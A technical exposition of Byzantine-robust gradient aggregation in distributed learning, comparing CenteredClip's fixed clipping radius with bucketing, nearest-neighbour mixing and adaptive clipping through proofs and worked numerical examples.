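The definition of a robust aggregator permits an error of cδρ², but c must be the same in every row. Even c = 50 allows an error of only 5 at ρ = 1, where an honest vector is typically about 0.7 from the honest average and the attackers' vectors are 45 times as far from it. CenteredClip doesn't shorten the attackers' vectors at all, though a median would give them little influence.

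This can reverse the direction of training. If the honest average has length 1, attackers who pull the opposite way turn it into a vector of length 2.16 that points backwards, so the server moves the model in a direction that increases its error.

More iterations do not help. Take the extreme case in which all honest workers send the same vector, and let e be the distance between the centre and that vector. The attackers send vectors so far away that the server always clips them, all in the direction in which the centre is already displaced. As long as e is at most τ, one update changes the distance to

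δe + δτ.

The honest workers pull the centre back by (1 − δ)e, which leaves δe, and the attackers add δτ. The distance stops changing when e = δe + δτ, which gives

e = δτ/(1− δ).

For τ = 31.6 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 3.5. A centre that starts 30 away from the honest vector is 6.2, 3.8 and 3.5 away after the first three updates. A centre that starts exactly at the honest vector moves 3.2 away after one update and 3.5 away after two. The definition requires exact recovery when ρ = 0, which no number of updates can achieve. With τ = 5 the limit is 5/9, which was the error in the earlier example of nine workers who all sent 10.

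A fixed radius does more harm the further the spread falls. If momentum on identical data reduces ρ² tenfold, a radius chosen at the start makes the permitted error about ten times larger than it should be, though the result may still be usable. With variance reduction or an overparameterised model, that factor can grow without limit.

In the 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 workers, some of them Byzantine, using clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum. The final accuracy hardly changed, which seems to contradict the theory, and they called the method very stable. But their attackers sent reversed gradients, gradients from wrongly labelled data, or small shifts within the honest noise. None of these attacks places vectors at the edge of the clipping radius, as an attacker would to exploit a radius that is too large. The experiment therefore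 shows that the radius has little effect on some well-known attacks, but it doesn't test the worst case.

### When the spread rises

A small radius guards against a falling spread, but it makes the server clip honest vectors when the spread rises. This can happen, for instance, when running averages start from zero or when the model moves away from the stored versions in a variance-reduced method.

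Clipping does no harm if the honest vectors lie symmetrically around the centre, because the clipped differences still cancel, but they don't cancel when the data is skewed. Suppose there are ten honest workers and no attackers. Eight hold −s and two hold 4s, so the average is 0 for every s. The clipping radius is 3, and the centre starts at 0, the correct average.

| s | Eight workers hold | Two workers hold | Estimate after one update | Estimate after many updates |
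|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | −1.0 | −1.25 |
| 10 | −10 | 40 | −1.8 | −9.25 |

For s = 0.5, the server clips nothing and the estimate is exact. For s = 2, it clips the two large values from 8 to 3. The differences then add up to −16 + 6 = −10, which moves the centre to −1. For s = 10, after many updates, the estimate is close to the majority's value, and the two workers with unusual data have almost no influence. The estimate now fails as the median does, because the radius is small relative to the spread.

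The damage is bounded, unlike when the variance falls. In this example the error after many updates never exceeds s, and ρ² grows with s², so the squared error stays below a fixed multiple of ρ². But this multiple does not shrink with δ. If the server expects 1 per cent of workers to be Byzantine, δρ² is about 0.09s², and for large s the squared error is eleven times δρ².

With one update per round, a small radius also causes a delay, because the centre moves by at most τ each round. Suppose all honest workers send the same vector, and it jumps from 0 to 50. With τ = 3, the centre is still 47 away after one round and needs about 17 rounds to catch up. If a tenth of the workers are attackers who pull backwards, they subtract 0.1τ from the honest workers' 0.9τ, and the centre advances by only 2.4 per round.

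Momentum makes this delay much shorter. If the gradients jump to 50 and α = 0.1, the running averages move to 5 in the first round, 9.5 in the second and 13.6 in the third. Without attackers, the centre is never more than about 5.5 behind them, and with a tenth of the workers pulling backwards it is never more than about 9.3 behind. (The running averages themselves take time to reach 50, but that delay exists under any aggregation rule.)

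### Why no constant radius works for every spread

Both kinds of failure follow from how CenteredClip responds to a change of scale. If every vector and the starting centre shrink by a factor of 1,000 while τ remains 31.6, the output is exactly one thousandth of what the rule would give on the original vectors with a radius of 31,600. Multiplying the vectors and the starting centre by any positive factor is therefore equivalent, apart from the scale of the output, to dividing the radius by that factor.

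A fixed τ can meet the bound at every ρ only if CenteredClip meets it on vectors with ρ = 1 at every radius. This is impossible, because an update from the honest average with radius r can introduce an error of δr, which exceeds any limit as r grows. Setting τ to zero also fails, because the centre would never move.

Other defences with a threshold based on a known noise level face the same difficulty. For example, Otsuka and colleagues derive a radius of 2G from a maximum gradient length G. In 2021, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed tracking workers over time and removing those that deviate too much. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the analysis of this method assumes a hard limit on the noise of every gradient, which rules out even Gaussian noise. Any cut-off based on such a limit must tolerate the noisiest round of the run. If honest noise later falls to a hundredth of the limit,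 attackers can still deviate up to the original cut-off.

The argument does not exclude rules whose output scales with the input vectors, such as medians and the trimmed mean. If the squared error of such a rule is at most cδ whenever ρ = 1, it is at most cδρ² at every positive ρ, since dividing all the vectors by ρ brings the spread to 1. The bound also holds at ρ = 0, because identical honest vectors satisfy the condition for every positive ρ, so the error must be zero.

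Scaling is not enough on its own, since the plain average and the coordinate-wise median also scale and neither meets the bound. CenteredClip would scale if the server calculated τ from the vectors in each round, so that the radius doubled whenever they did. But the calculation would have to withstand attackers. If the server used the average distance from the centre, for example, a single attacker could make the radius arbitrarily large by sending a distant enough vector.

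## How bucketing turns standard aggregators into agnostic ones

The medians and Krum already scale with their inputs, but their squared error stays near ρ² no matter how few attackers the server allows for. CenteredClip is a new rule that avoids this problem but needs a radius. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues instead apply the medians and Krum to modified inputs.

Given n vectors and a bucket size s, the server does the following in each round:

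1. It shuffles the vectors at random.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into groups of s, called buckets, and averages each one. This gives ⌈n/s⌉ averages, which is n/s rounded up.
3. It passes the averages to a standard aggregator, such as the geometric median, and uses the result to update the model.

With s = 1 the server only shuffles, and with s = n it computes the plain average. The useful sizes lie between these.

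The ±1 example shows why averaging helps. Suppose that, of a million honest workers, half hold +1 and half hold −1, and the server averages them in random pairs. About half of the pairs contain one of each and average 0, a quarter average +1 and a quarter average −1. The median of these averages is 0, the true mean, and it stays 0 if a few workers switch sign.

If s does not divide n, the last bucket is smaller than the others. The paper's pseudocode still divides that bucket's sum by s, which shrinks the average towards zero. With 25 workers and s = 2, for instance, the thirteenth bucket holds a single vector, and the pseudocode halves it. The proof divides by the number of vectors in the bucket, which is clearly the intended rule. The calculations below assume that s divides n.

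### Earlier forms of the idea

Bucketing resembles the median of means, as Allouah and colleagues point out. Since the 1980s, statisticians have used this method to estimate a mean by splitting a sample into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. In the usual statistical setting, all the points come from one distribution, so any split works. Workers may hold very different data, so bucketing relies on a new shuffle in every round to avoid always grouping a worker with the same others.

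In 2021, Yi-Rui Yang and Wu-Jun Li published a method closer to bucketing, buffered asynchronous SGD (stochastic gradient descent), for servers that do not wait for slow workers. The server collects incoming gradients in several buffers and aggregates the buffer averages. Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as parallel work with a different purpose. The server reassigns the buffers only when a timer runs out, so the buffer averages, unlike clean bucket averages, may have different distributions.

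An earlier version of the bucketing paper used a variant called resampling. The server made s copies of every vector and distributed them among n buckets of size s. Training converged at almost the same rate with either method, but bucketing leaves the aggregator with fewer vectors to process.

### A smaller spread and a larger contaminated share

A bucket is contaminated if it holds at least one Byzantine vector, and clean otherwise. One Byzantine vector can set the average of its bucket to any value, so the aggregator has to treat the whole bucket as Byzantine, including any honest vectors in it. Each Byzantine worker contaminates at most one bucket, so at most δn of the n/s buckets are contaminated, a share of at most sδ. With buckets of five, if 4 per cent of workers are Byzantine, up to 20 per cent of buckets are contaminated.

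In return, the clean averages lie closer together than the original vectors. Take two clean buckets, A and B, and match their members one to one, so that a₁ goes with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and so on. The difference between the two averages is

y_A − y_B = (1/s) · Σ (x_{aₖ} − x_{bₖ}),

where the sum runs over the s matched pairs. Squaring the sum produces s squared distances between honest workers, each at most ρ² on average. It also produces products of the form (x_a − x_b) · (x_c − x_d) for four different honest workers. Swapping c and d reverses the sign of such a product, and a random shuffle makes both orders equally likely, so the products average to zero. This leaves

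E‖y_A − y_B‖² ≤ (1/s²) · sρ² = ρ²/s.

This argument needs no randomness except the shuffle. Karimireddy and colleagues state their lemma for independent random vectors, but the argument also works for any fixed list of honest vectors if ρ² is their average squared distance over all pairs, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' definition. A clean bucket is a random sample of the honest workers, so over the shuffles, its average has expected value x̄. An honest worker with unusual data is therefore as likely as any other honest worker to influence a given clean bucket.

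### Choosing the bucket size

Suppose the base rule works as long as the contaminated share is at most δ_max. The largest bucket size that respects this limit is

s = ⌊δ_max/δ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A median-type rule has an error of the same order as the spread of its inputs. That spread is now ρ²/s, or roughly δρ²/δ_max, so an error of order ρ² has become one of order δρ².

The server can compute s once, before training, from δ and δ_max. Shuffling, averaging, the medians and Krum involve no length scale, so the whole procedure meets its bound at every value of ρ² without needing ρ² as an input. This does not hold if the server passes the bucket averages to CenteredClip, which still needs a radius.

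The formula also works in extreme cases. If the server assumes there are no attackers, it can put all the vectors into one bucket and return the exact average, as the definition requires for δ = 0. If all honest vectors are equal, the clean averages equal the same vector, and a median returns it because they form a majority. If δ is more than half of δ_max, the formula gives s = 1 and the server uses the base rule unchanged. The base rule's error of order ρ² still meets the bound, because ρ² is less than 2δρ²/δ_max in this case.

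### The proof for the geometric median

Let m be the number of buckets, b the number of contaminated ones, and ŷ the geometric median of the bucket averages y₁, …, y_m. The proof compares the averages' total distance from ŷ with their total distance from x̄.

For a clean bucket i, the triangle inequality gives

‖ŷ − yᵢ‖ ≥ ‖ŷ − x̄‖ − ‖yᵢ − x̄‖.

For a contaminated bucket j, the proof uses the same inequality the other way round:

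‖ŷ − yⱼ‖ ≥ ‖yⱼ − x̄‖ − ‖ŷ − x̄‖.

Adding these up over all the buckets gives

Σ_all ‖ŷ − yᵢ‖ ≥ (m − 2b)‖ŷ − x̄‖ + Σ_contaminated ‖yⱼ − x̄‖ − Σ_clean ‖yᵢ − x̄‖.

The left side is the smallest possible total distance, so it is at most the total distance from x̄, which is Σ_contaminated ‖yⱼ − x̄‖ + Σ_clean ‖yᵢ − x̄‖. The contaminated terms cancel, and

(m − 2b)‖ŷ − x̄‖ ≤ 2 · Σ_clean ‖yᵢ − x̄‖.

The right-hand side of the bound contains only clean averages, so attackers cannot weaken the bound by their choice of vectors, even if they know in advance which workers will share a bucket. The proof assumes only that the shuffle is random and that attackers cannot take over different workers after seeing it.

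The right side is a sum over m − b clean buckets. Squaring both sides, and using the fact that the square of a sum of k numbers is at most k times the sum of their squares, gives

‖ŷ − x̄‖² ≤ (4(m − b)/(m − 2b)²) · Σ_clean ‖yᵢ − x̄‖².

On average over the shuffles, each squared distance on the right is at most ρ²/s, so

E‖ŷ − x̄‖² ≤ (4(m − b)²/(m − 2b)²) · ρ²/s.

Now write δ_max = 1/2 − ν, where ν is the safety margin below one half. The contaminated share b/m is at most 1/2 − ν, so m − 2b is at least 2νm. Since m − b is at most m, the fraction is at most 4m²/(4ν²m²) = 1/ν². Putting in s = δ_max/δ gives

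E‖ŷ − x̄‖² ≤ ρ²/(ν²s) = δρ²/(ν²(1/2 − ν)).

The geometric median with bucketing is thus an agnostic robust aggregator with c = 1/(ν²(1/2 − ν)). The paper prints c = 1/(ν(1/2 − ν)) because its last step drops a factor of ν from the term ρ²/(ν²s) in the line before. The correct constant is 64 rather than 16 for δ_max = 1/4, and about 890 rather than 44 for δ_max = 0.45. Its minimum is 54, at δ_max = 1/6. The order δρ² is unaffected, but the correct constant grows much faster as the safety margin ν shrinks.

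Much of the lost ground can be recovered, since the proof is loose in two places. The average squared distance of a clean bucket from x̄ is at most ρ²/(2s), half of what the proof allows, because ρ² measures distances between two workers and not from the mean. (This also makes up for rounding s down, which can cost up to a factor of two.) And m − b is less than m whenever there is contamination. Using both facts, the bound becomes

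E‖ŷ − x̄‖² ≤ (2(1 − sδ)²/(1 − 2sδ)²) · ρ²/s.

The table evaluates this for 1,200 workers, of whom 12 are Byzantine (δ = 0.01), with ρ² = 1.

| Bucket size s | Buckets | Largest contaminated share | Spread of clean averages | Bound on the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1% | 1 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 120 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 60 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 40 | 30% | 0.033 | 0.20 |
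| 40 | 30 | 40% | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 24 | 50% | 0.02 | none |

At first, larger buckets help almost in proportion to their size. Beyond about s = 22, the added contamination hurts more than the extra averaging helps, and at s = 50 the attackers may control half of the buckets. For any small δ, the best size gives a contaminated share of about 22 per cent, and the constant c is then about 18. A server that follows the theorem with δ_max just below one half would pick s = 49 here, which is too large.

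### Krum and the coordinate-wise median

Krum is harder to analyse because it returns one of its inputs. The expected squared distance between two clean averages is at most ρ²/s if the server fixes the two buckets in advance, but Krum picks its bucket after comparing all of them, and it might pick an unusual one. Suppose each of 100 clean averages is independently 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Each has a variance of about 1, but at least one equals 10 in 63 per cent of cases. A proof that allows for the most unusual clean bucket therefore gives a bound that can be weaker by a factor as large as the number of buckets. Karimireddy and colleagues remark that this problem was overlooked in the original 2017 analysis of Krum.

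Their own proof adds up distances over many buckets and so avoids the extra factor, but it works only if fewer than a quarter of the buckets are contaminated. For δ_max = 1/4 − ν they obtain

c = 4/(3ν(1/4 − ν)),

which is at least 85. Allouah and colleagues later bounded the error of a slightly modified Krum for any Byzantine share below one half, so the limit of a quarter seems to come from the method of proof.

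In an experiment with 20 workers, Karimireddy and colleagues recorded whose vectors Krum selected while the Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels. Without bucketing, Krum selected a Byzantine worker's vector almost every time. With buckets of two or three, the selections were spread much more evenly over the workers.

For the coordinate-wise median, the theorem contains an extra factor d, the number of coordinates. This equals the number of model parameters, which may be in the billions. The proof treats each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem, bounds the squared deviation in that coordinate by the squared length of the whole vector, and adds up the d bounds. With the slip corrected, this gives c = d/(ν²(1/2 − ν)).

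The factor is unnecessary. The squared deviations in the separate coordinates add up to the squared length, so adding them before taking the bound gives the same constant as for the geometric median. Karimireddy and colleagues suspected that the factor came from how they measured the noise. Allouah and colleagues used this kind of coordinate-by-coordinate sum to remove the dependence on d from the analysis of the rule without bucketing.

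Bucketing does less for the trimmed mean, whose error already shrinks with δ, and can even remove that advantage. With 17 workers, two of them Byzantine, buckets of four produce five averages. If the server drops the two largest and two smallest values in each coordinate, only the median remains. Allouah and colleagues note that the trimmed mean and the median coincided after bucketing in one of their experimental setups.

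### Twelve workers

Suppose seven honest workers send 0 and three send 10, so the honest average is 3, and two Byzantine workers also send 0. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. Because the attackers copy an honest worker, no filter can distinguish them from the original, and the copied worker's data gain weight relative to everyone else's. Nine of the twelve numbers are 0, so the median is 0 and its squared error from the honest average is 9.

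With s = 2, the server forms six random pairs. If the three 10s fall into different pairs, the averages are 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5, and the median (the midpoint of the two middle values) is 2.5. The second 10 avoids being paired with the first with probability 10/11, and the third then avoids both with probability 8/10, so this happens with probability 8/11. Otherwise two of the 10s share a pair. The averages are then 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10, and the median is 0. The expected squared error is

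(8/11) · 0.5² + (3/11) · 3² = 29/11 ≈ 2.64.

If every number were ten times as large, the median would be 25 or 0 and the expected squared error would be 264. Both this error and ρ² would be a hundred times as large as before. The server would still use pairs and would have nothing to retune.

Buckets of three would reduce the expected squared error further, to 1.09, but only because these attackers send a value as mild as 0. They could contaminate two of the four buckets. If they did, and each sent 1,000,000 instead, the two contaminated averages would exceed 333,000, and the median would lie halfway between one of them and a clean average. With buckets of two, at most two of the six are contaminated, so both middle values stay within the range of the clean averages.

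### What a bad shuffle can do

The guarantee for bucketing holds on average over shuffles. Allouah and colleagues object that this badly weakens the method in the worst case. The server might group similar workers together by chance, leaving the clean averages as far apart as the original vectors were. Bucketing then has no benefit in that round, and the contaminated share may still rise s-fold.

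This can happen in the example if the two attackers send 1,000,000 each. Without bucketing, the median is still 0, with a squared error of 9. Bucketing in pairs helps on average, reducing the expected squared error to 6.61. But in two shuffles out of eleven, each attacker is paired with an honest 0, two of the 10s are paired together, and the third 10 is paired with a 0. The clean averages are then 0, 0, 5 and 10, and the two contaminated ones are about 500,000. The median is 7.5, with a squared error of 20.25, more than twice the error without bucketing.

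### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose an alternative called nearest-neighbour mixing, which also averages vectors before aggregation but chooses them by distance instead of at random. If f of the n workers are Byzantine, the server replaces each vector xᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f vectors closest to xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. It then passes the n new vectors to a standard aggregator.

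In the example, n − f = 10, so each vector is replaced by the average of its ten nearest neighbours. When the attackers send 0, the ten nearest neighbours of a 0 are nine 0s and one 10, which average 1. The nearest neighbours of a 10 are three 10s and seven 0s, which average 3. The median of nine 1s and three 3s is 1, which has a squared error of 4. When the attackers send 1,000,000, the ten nearest neighbours of every honest vector are the ten honest vectors, which average 3, so the median equals the honest mean.

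| Squared error in the example | Attackers send 0 | Attackers send 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 9 | 9 |
| Pairs, then median: average over shuffles | 2.64 | 6.61 |
| Pairs, then median: worst shuffle | 9 | 20.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | 4 | 0 |

On average, neither repair is better against both attacks. Mixing excludes distant vectors entirely, so attackers do better by staying close to the honest ones, as in a mimic attack.

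The general bound follows from comparing the set S of the n − f honest workers with the set N of the n − f nearest neighbours of an honest vector xᵢ. At most f members of N are outside S, and because the sets have the same size, equally many members of S are missing from N. The difference yᵢ − x̄ is therefore 1/(n − f) times a sum of at most 2f terms, each of which is, up to sign, the difference between xᵢ and a vector that belongs to only one of the two sets. The squared length of that sum is at most 2f times the sum of the terms' squared lengths.

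The intruders cannot be far away. The n − f nearest neighbours of xᵢ have the smallest total squared distance from xᵢ of any n − f vectors, so the intruders' squared distances add up to no more than those of all the honest workers. The same limit holds for the missing vectors, which are honest themselves. Hence

‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ (4f/(n − f)²) · Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers j. On average over the honest workers i, the sum equals 2(n − f)V, where V is the variance of the honest vectors around x̄. The average of ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest workers is therefore at most

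(8f/(n − f)) · V.

This holds for every list of vectors, without shuffling them or taking an expectation. It covers both the variance of the mixed vectors and any shift of their average away from x̄ caused by mixing.

Allouah and colleagues call a rule (f, κ)-robust if it meets their bound of κV on the squared error. They prove that mixing followed by such a rule is (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

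When attackers are rare, a median has a κ of about 4, so κ′ is about 40f/n. This is the order that the definition of an agnostic robust aggregator requires. Like bucketing, the procedure uses no length scale, and the server only has to supply f.

To compare this with bucketing, one has to convert κ into c. The expected value of V is at most ρ²/2, so an error of κV is at most κρ²/2 on average. Setting this equal to cδρ² with δ = f/n gives

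c = κn/(2f).

With 100 workers, a median alone has c ≈ 25 if ten are Byzantine but c ≈ 204 if only one is, so no single constant covers every δ. After mixing, κ′ is about 40f/n when attackers are rare, so c is about 20. This is close to the 18 that the sharper calculation gave for bucketing with a geometric median. The trimmed mean alone has c ≈ 3 when attackers are rare.

If more than about 9 per cent of the workers are Byzantine, the bound for mixing is larger, and so weaker, than the bound for the median alone. Mixing can still reduce the error, as in the example, where a sixth of the workers are Byzantine, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

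Mixing also had a precursor in networks without a server. In 2022 Farhadkhani and colleagues had each honest machine in such a network average the vectors nearest to its own. A server has no vector of its own that it can trust, so mixing repeats this averaging around every worker's vector. This requires the distances between all pairs of workers' vectors, which makes mixing slower than bucketing when there are many workers.

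### When an average over shuffles is enough

The objection matters if the server needs a small error in every round, but proving that training converges requires only a small expected error. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the expected loss after each step of the model, and the aggregator enters that bound only through E‖x̂ − x̄‖², multiplied by the step size. A bad shuffle counts in proportion to its probability, so in the example with attackers at 1,000,000, the proof would use 6.61, not 20.25. Attackers cannot make bad shuffles more frequent, because the server draws a new shuffle each round. Gorbunov and colleagues build their variance-reduced method on the same kind of aggregator, and their definition also bounds only the expected squared error.

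A guarantee in expectation leaves more to chance in any particular run. If every worker computes its gradient on all of its data, training with nearest-neighbour mixing is deterministic, and Allouah and colleagues can bound the final error with certainty. Bucketing's shuffles are random even then. In ordinary training, where workers sample small batches, both guarantees hold only in expectation. Allouah and colleagues still regard theirs as strictly stronger because it averages only over the choice of data and of the final model, while the guarantee for bucketing also averages over the shuffles. Mixing also performed better in their experiments under several attacks, and in the heterogeneous runs, accuracy often varied more between random seeds with bucketing.

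## Clipping radii that follow the variance

Bucketing avoids choosing a clipping radius by using rules that have none. The 2022 version of the bucketing paper left open whether CenteredClip could set its own radius with a proof that the method still works. Gaucher and colleagues have since shown that it can, using their Huber estimator, when the server receives all n vectors before combining them. Because the estimator takes only the vectors and f as inputs, its coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) makes it an agnostic robust aggregator with c = 1/(1 − 3δ), which is about 1.4 when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine.

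This result does not cover servers that receive vectors from only a few workers per round, or that process each vector as soon as it arrives. Other proposals address those cases. Another proposal sets a threshold for clipping vectors before a different rule combines them.

### A radius from sorted distances

The ideal radius depends only on the honest vectors, and the server doesn't know which vectors are honest. Let M again be the sum of the honest workers' squared distances from the centre, divided by n. In 2023, He and colleagues proposed a clipping threshold for networks without a server. With equal weights it becomes √(M/δ), and it limits the squared error from clipping to 4δM. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* points out that this threshold requires knowing exactly which workers are honest, and that it is unclear whether the guarantee would hold with an estimate.

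Sorting the distances gets around this. Suppose the server sets τ to the (2f + 1)-th largest distance from the centre. At most f of the 2f + 1 farthest vectors are Byzantine, so at least f + 1 honest vectors lie at a distance of τ or more. Their squared distances add up to at least (f + 1)τ², while those of all honest vectors add up to nM. Hence

τ² ≤ nM/(f + 1) < M/δ,

and the radius stays below the one that He and colleagues would set with full knowledge.

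The radius isn't too small either, because at most 2f vectors lie beyond it. Let h be the number of honest vectors that the server clips, and dᵢ the distance of vector i from the centre. Clipping bias and Byzantine pull together shift the average by at most

(1/n) · (Σ_clipped honest (dᵢ − τ) + fτ).

If h is at least f, the terms in τ sum to at most zero, and the rest is a sum of at most 2f honest distances. If h is less than f, at least f + 1 − h further honest vectors lie at distance exactly τ, so their distances sum to at least the remaining (f − h)τ. In both cases the bracket is at most the sum of 2f honest distances. Since the squares of all honest distances sum to nM, such a sum is at most √(2f · nM), so the squared shift is at most 2δM.

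This replaces the δM of the ideal radius in the earlier analysis. If e is the distance between the centre and x̄ before an update, the distance afterwards is at most

√(2δ(1 − δ)(V + e²)) + δe.

For δ below one third, repeated updates lower this bound to a limit of e² = 2δV/(1 − 3δ), with the same coefficient that Gaucher and colleagues give. At δ = 0.1, each update removes about 70 per cent of the gap between the bound and its limit.

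A server without a good starting centre can start from the coordinate-wise median, whose squared error is at most about 5V at δ = 0.1. The bound then falls to 1.6V after one update, 0.66V after two and 0.39V after three, and its limit is 0.29V. When δ is very small, one update from the median reduces the squared error to about 10δV. The median and the distances both scale with the vectors, so the server needs to supply only f and doesn't have to set a length.

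Attackers have little control over this radius, because they can only move τ between the (2f + 1)-th and the (f + 1)-th largest honest distance. τ takes the smaller value if they stay close to the centre, and the larger if they send distant vectors, which occupy the first f places in the ranking.

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives an example in which all honest workers send 0 and the Byzantine workers send τ/2. Starting from 0, CenteredClip with a fixed radius τ returns δτ/2. If the radius is instead set to the (2f + 1)-th largest distance from 0, the radius is 0 and the estimate stays at the correct value, 0.

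A radius set from the sorted distances also grows when the workers' vectors move away from the centre. In the earlier example of a sudden jump from 0 to 50, a centre with τ = 3 moved 2.4 per round while a tenth of the workers pulled backwards. With sorted distances, τ is 50 in the first round, and the centre moves to 40 in that round.

### Other statistics of the received vectors

Using the median distance as the clipping radius clips too much. In the earlier example of ten honest workers, eight at −s and two at 4s, with the centre at the true mean of 0, the median distance is s. The server therefore cuts the two large values to s, and the estimate drops to −0.6s, even if the server is set to tolerate no attackers. The number of clipped vectors has to shrink with f. For f = 0, the rule above uses the largest distance, so it clips nothing and returns the exact mean.

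The minimum length is worse, because a single worker can set it. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses two bounds, and the server shortens every update longer than the larger bound to the smaller one, which is the minimum length over all workers' updates. An attacker who sends a nearly zero vector can therefore shrink all the long updates to almost nothing, including honest ones. The paper reports that this clipping makes an existing filter, FoolsGold, much more robust, but a formula with this weakness cannot replace a limit on the number of attackers.

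Workers could also report their own variance. In *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (2025), each machine reports a statistical estimate computed from its data and an estimated variance for it. The server takes the geometric median of the reported variances and uses it to scale a Huber-type rule. A minority of Byzantine machines cannot move this median arbitrarily far. The paper proves that, despite contamination, the error shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the total amount of data.

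However, a worker by itself can measure only its own noise σ². When workers train on different local data, the spread among honest workers also includes the heterogeneity ζ². If σ² = 0.01 and ζ² = 1, a radius based on the workers' noise reports would be about ten times too small.

### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, use clipping as a preliminary step. (The paper shares four authors with the one that introduced nearest-neighbour mixing.) Their method, adaptive robust clipping or ARC, works as follows:

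1. The server sorts the n vectors by length.
2. It computes k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋, which always lies between f and 2f.
3. It takes the length of the (k + 1)-th longest vector as the threshold C, and shortens the k longest vectors to this length.
4. It passes all n vectors to a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing.

With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the server in ARC clips the 18 longest vectors. Unlike CenteredClip, it measures lengths from zero rather than from a centre.

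Several groups had already clipped gradients at this step with a constant threshold. Allouah and colleagues found that this helped against only some attacks. On handwritten digits, with ten honest workers and three Byzantine ones, a threshold of 2 worked against reversed gradients but failed completely against wrong labels.

They also prove that clipping at a constant threshold C removes the guarantee of any aggregation rule applied afterwards. Suppose all honest workers send the same vector, of length 2C. V is then zero, so the error bound κV is zero for any finite κ, and the rule has to return that vector exactly. But the server's clipping has already halved the vector, so the rule returns the halved version, with an error of C.

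With ARC, the coefficient rises only from κ to

κ + 2f/(n − 2f),

which is at most 3κ because no rule has a κ below f/(n − 2f). The proof has to limit how far clipping moves the honest average. If x̄ is no longer than C, the length that clipping removes from an honest vector xᵢ is at most ‖xᵢ‖ − ‖x̄‖. This is at most ‖xᵢ − x̄‖, a deviation that V already includes. If x̄ is longer than C, each unclipped honest vector falls short of x̄ by at least ‖x̄‖ − C, so V must again be large. The squared shift is therefore at most V times the number of clipped honest vectors divided by the number of unclipped ones. The choice of k keeps this ratio at or below 2f/(n − 2f), whereas a constant threshold may leave no honest vector unclipped.

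Attackers cannot raise C above the length of the longest honest vector, because there are only f of them and k is at least f. They can lower C by sending short vectors, but only to the (k + 1)-th largest honest length. ARC's output is therefore never longer than the longest honest vector. The standard rules alone do not ensure this.

In the worst case, ARC triples the coefficient, but it often helped a great deal in experiments. When the workers' local data were very different and one of the eleven workers was Byzantine, ARC raised the lowest accuracy over five attacks from about 15 per cent to more than 85 per cent. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to the limit on output length, which matters most when the model starts from parameters with small gradients. When they multiplied the initial parameters by five, accuracy was about 10 per cent with or without ARC.

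Their theorem on this effect shows that small initial gradients let ARC get the training error below its usual lower limit. But the theorem applies only if the Byzantine fraction is within one part in 640 of the largest fraction that any method tolerates in the general case, and often the fraction must be much closer. If that largest fraction is 10 per cent, for example, the actual fraction must exceed 9.98 per cent. The experiments show gains over a much wider range of fractions, which the theorem doesn't explain.

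### Ten vectors whose spread falls tenfold

ARC's threshold adapts to the length of the vectors, not to their spread. In the earlier example, the nine honest workers send 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 12. Here the Byzantine worker sends −1,000. Later in training, the honest values are ten times closer to their average of 10. They are now 9.8, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.2, and the Byzantine worker still sends −1,000.

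For n = 10 and f = 1, ARC has k = 1, so C is the second-largest length, which is 12 in the first phase and 10.2 in the second. The rule based on sorted distances uses the third-largest distance from the centre. After many updates in each phase, its radius settles at 2.25 in the first and 0.225 in the second.

| Rule | Radius at first | Radius later | Error at first | Error later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
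| CenteredClip with τ = 5, many updates | 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ARC, then plain average | 12 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 2.02 |
| ARC, then trimmed mean | 12 | 10.2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| CenteredClip with the third-largest distance, many updates | 2.25 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

After ARC, the attacker's value is −12 and later −10.2, so it still has the wrong sign. A plain average keeps most of that error, so ARC can't replace a robust rule. With or without ARC, the trimmed mean in this example discards the attacker's value, and its error falls as the spread falls.

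ARC's threshold can follow the spread if the server first subtracts a centre from every vector and adds it back at the end. Shifting all vectors by the same amount changes neither side of the inequality that defines κ, so ARC's guarantee holds for any centre fixed in advance. With a centre of 9, the threshold in the first round would be 3 instead of 12.

### Clipping in proportion to the model's last step

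Sorting works only if the server can bound how many of the vectors it receives come from attackers. A server that samples a few of its workers in each round can't always do this, because most of the sample may happen to be Byzantine. Most of the sorted lengths and distances then come from the attackers' vectors.

Malinovsky and colleagues therefore base the radius on something the server knows without asking the workers, which is how far it has just moved the model. In most rounds of their method, a sampled worker computes how much its gradient has changed between the previous model x_old and the new one x_new, using the same training examples for both. The server clips each reported change to length

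λ = 2𝓛‖x_new − x_old‖,

combines the clipped changes with an agnostic rule, such as a median after bucketing, and adds the result to its previous gradient estimate. With a small probability p, a round instead uses full gradients from a larger group of workers, chosen so that attackers cannot exceed the share that the rule tolerates.

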